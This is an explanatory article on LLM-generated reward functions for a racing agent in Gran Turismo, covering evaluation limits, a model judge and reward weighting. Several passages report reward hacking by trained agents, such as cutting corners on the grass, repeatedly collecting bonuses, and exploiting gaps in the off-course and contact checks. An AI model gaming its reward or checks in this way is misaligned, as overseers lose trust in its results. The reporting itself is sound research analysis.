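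More pairs might not be enough. Muslimani and colleagues calculated a similar coefficient for Lunar Lander, a small game about landing a spacecraft. The game's own reward scored 0.62, while rewards fitted to a person's preferences scored 0.80 to 0.88. But agents trained on the game's own reward landed on the target pad every time, and agents trained on the fitted rewards did so 50% or 70% of the time, depending on the fitting method. Filtering by this coefficient would have removed the reward that produced the most reliable landings.

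The filter can also only detect exploits that appear in the recorded drives. If none of the recorded agents cut a corner, a reward with no track-limit penalty can score as well as one with the penalty.

### Shortcuts in the evaluation

All the experiments used a Mercedes-AMG GT3 on the full Lago Maggiore circuit. Ma and colleagues ran three versions of the method ten times each. The first was the full loop. The second generated only one reward per round, so there was nothing to filter or compare. The third replaced the person's feedback with a summary written by a language model.

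The final agents raced over four laps against 19 built-in drivers, starting from last place. Each agent drove 100 races, and the team kept the middle half of the results. Some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, so the team recorded how long each agent spent off course and touching other cars, as well as its finishing position.

The researchers trained five GT Sophy agents from different random starting points and used the longest contact time and the longest time off course among the five as limits. Any agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

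These limits catch an agent that cuts corners habitually, and they are probably tight, since GT Sophy trains with penalties for both offences. But time off the track is a crude measure of a shortcut. In the invented chicane, crossing 100 m of grass takes 3.3 seconds at 30 m/s and 1.4 seconds at 70 m/s, so the faster, more advantageous cut uses less of the allowance. Contact time has a similar weakness, because a brief, hard shove that takes a rival out of the race counts for less than a long, harmless brush.

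An agent could also pass while doing as badly as the worst GT Sophy agent on contact and the worst on track limits. Keeping only the middle half of the races may hide occasional very bad ones. Neither limit covers walls, so an agent that leaned on a barrier through a bend would pass as long as it stayed on the track and away from other cars.

The test favours GT Sophy, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because the five agents that set the limits can't fail it. A sixth GT Sophy agent trained in the same way would have a one-in-six chance of being the worst of the six on contact, and the same chance on time off course, so its risk of disqualification would be between 17% and 33%.

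### What the three versions achieved

| | Full method | One reward per round | No human feedback | GT Sophy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs whose agent stayed within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | All, by definition |
| Runs whose agent placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Average distance to the leading car, best agent | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m |

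About eight in ten new copies of GT Sophy would be valid agents, so the full method's ten out of ten is a strong result. But the gap between ten and eight is weak evidence that training five agents per round helps. If two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as ten against eight about half the time, and one as large as ten against three only about three times in a thousand.

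The best agent of each version beat a human expert with 25 years of experience in the series, who averaged 549 m behind the leader. But picking the best of ten runs overstates how well the method usually works, and seven of the ten full runs didn't beat GT Sophy. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes the same pattern in other control problems, where the average generated reward fails and a designer has to run the search several times to find a good one.

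Sony AI suggests that this work could automate the most laborious step in applying reinforcement learning to a new problem, at least where the goal is easy to put into words. The results support this for one car on one track, with a person commenting on every round.

The loop also produced agents for two unusual goals, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible while otherwise obeying the rules. One run for each goal was enough to satisfy the people who watched the result, but Ma and colleagues can't say how close these agents are to the best possible performance.

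### What the person added

When the person's feedback was removed, the number of valid agents out of ten fell by seven. Ma and colleagues write that the rewards diverged in quality from round to round without it.

One possible reason is that the researchers told the replacement, a language model, to summarise the agent's driving objectively and not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad. A summary could therefore mention that the car crossed the grass without calling it a fault. The next prompt presented this summary as the true account of the agent's driving. A person would presumably have objected to the shortcut. The experiment doesn't show whether the person was better at noticing bad driving or freer to criticise it.

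The judge saw only the first lap of each race, or the first three minutes if the lap took longer, split into 15-second clips. It also had to pick one agent from every pair, so if all five cut corners, it would still choose a winner.

To test the judge, ten people who knew the game picked the better driver from the same pairs. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Who agreed with the human judges | Agreement |
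| --- | --- |
| Other humans | 78.54% |
| Model with video and driving data | 74.14% |
| Model with driving data only | 71.48% |
| Model with video only | 62.96% |

Given both video and driving data, such as the car's recorded positions and speeds, the model agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Most of that agreement came from the driving data. People judged from video alone, and the model was much worse when it had only video.

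More recent systems for robots use newer models and rely more on video. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a simulated humanoid that gently pushes a package to a target. Rewards revised using only training statistics produced a robot that threw the package. The statistics looked fine because the package reached the target. When a model watched the video and scored each part of the task separately, the revised rewards produced a robot that pushed the package as asked. A shortcut in a race is similar, since the finishing position looks fine and the fault is in how the car got there.

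### Which terms the model wrote

Ma and colleagues took 200 rewards generated by the full method, 20 from each run, and sorted their terms into ten common categories. The last column shows the closest counterpart to each category in the hand-written rewards.

| Term | Share of rewards | Hand-written counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress along the track | 100% | Progress reward |
| Leaving the track | 100% | Off-course penalty |
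| Collisions | 100% | Collision penalties |
| Smooth driving | 91% | Steering penalties of the camera agents |
| Clean overtaking | 59% | Passing bonus |
| Gaining places | 58.5% | Passing bonus |
| Staying near the centreline | 55% | Distance penalty in WRC6 |
| Crossing the finish line | 15.5% | Bári's bonus for finishing |
| Closing on the car ahead | 8.5% | Passing bonus |
| Overtaking off the track | 3.5% | GT Sophy's passing bonus, switched off in two chicanes |

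The model included the three main terms every time, but it had some help. The goal mentions rules and sportsmanship, and the researchers gave the model the one-tyre definition of out of bounds. GT Sophy's reward had also been public since 2022, so the model may have learned from descriptions of it.

More than half the generated rewards encourage the car to stay near the centreline. The same remedy kept the WRC6 cars from learning a racing line. The ten categories don't include wall contact, which GT Sophy's reward penalises. Some of the collision terms may cover walls, but if they don't, neither the generated rewards nor the evaluation would discourage wall-riding.

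The penalty for overtaking off the track is the most specific response in the list to an exploit. Only seven rewards included it, and all seven could come from one or two runs, since each round builds on the one before. The other rewards relied on the general off-course penalty to outweigh any places gained on the grass.

### The right terms at the wrong weights

Nearly every generated reward could be made to resemble the best one by changing its weights. Ma and colleagues used the reward from their best run as a reference and measured how closely the other rewards' values followed it at each step of a varied set of recorded laps. After they adjusted the weights to fit, the average correlation was close to 1.

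The researchers then adjusted the weights of two rewards from poor runs in this way and trained new agents on them. One agent improved. The other gained places but spent more time in collisions than expected from the reference agent, even though the two rewards now agreed almost perfectly.

Correlation can miss a difference in contact penalties because contact is rare. Suppose an agent's progress varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and it touches another car in 1% of steps. Two rewards both give 1 point per metre of progress, but one deducts 6 points for each step of contact and the other deducts 3. Their correlation is 0.98. Even a reward with no contact penalty would have a correlation of 0.93 with the first. The difference still matters greatly in training, because an agent that gains by shoving other cars will do it more and more often.

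This also weakens the finding that the generated rewards differ mainly in their weights. Two rewards could give quite different scores to a rare event, such as a pass on the grass, and still look nearly identical over a set of ordinary laps.

Similarity to GT Sophy's reward hardly predicted results either. Its correlation with finishing position, where lower is better, was −0.177. Agents whose rewards were closer to GT Sophy's therefore tended to finish very slightly better, but similarity explained only about 3% of the variation. The agents were trained for 300 epochs and had probably not finished learning.

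### Foreseeing an exploit or pricing it

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that, for well-known exploits, setting the penalty's weight is harder than thinking of the penalty. All 200 rewards from the full method penalise leaving the track, but some agents in the study still took illegal shortcuts. Ma and colleagues don't say which version of the method produced those agents, so some may have been trained without the penalty.

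The language model had little basis for setting the weights, because it had the names of the game's variables but not the physics. It had to guess how fast a car can cross the grass and how much time that saves. In the invented chicane, the break-even weight for the squared penalty more than doubles when the car's speed across the grass rises from 216 to 252 km/h.

People find reward design hard too. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners tuned a reward for Lunar Lander by choosing weights for eight terms that were already written. The five who worked without the alignment score adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. For the six who had the score, the figure was 63%. The groups are small, but the game's own weights give 100%, so most participants didn't find weights that work well.

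A reward with fewer aims has fewer weights to balance. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises a reward for steering through curves. Its instructions are to ignore speed, which a separate model handles.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards written by language models for small grid puzzles. One of the two most common faults was a bonus that the agent could keep collecting without finishing the task, the same fault that allows back-and-forth driving. Describing the known faults in the prompt produced much of the improvement they got from diagnosing each failed reward.

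Few generated rewards covered less obvious exploits such as overtaking on the grass, and the evaluation did not include time off course until agents had taken shortcuts. The loopholes GT Sophy found in its designers' rules about blame were even harder to predict, because they depended on how the agent and its opponents drove.

Choosing reward weights takes less work if it can wait until after training, as with Capobianco and colleagues' adjustable agent. In Ma and colleagues' loop, testing a different weight means training another agent for about two days. The adjustable agent trained on weights of up to 12,000 for saving tyres and 105 for saving fuel, which shows how little the size of a weight means on its own.
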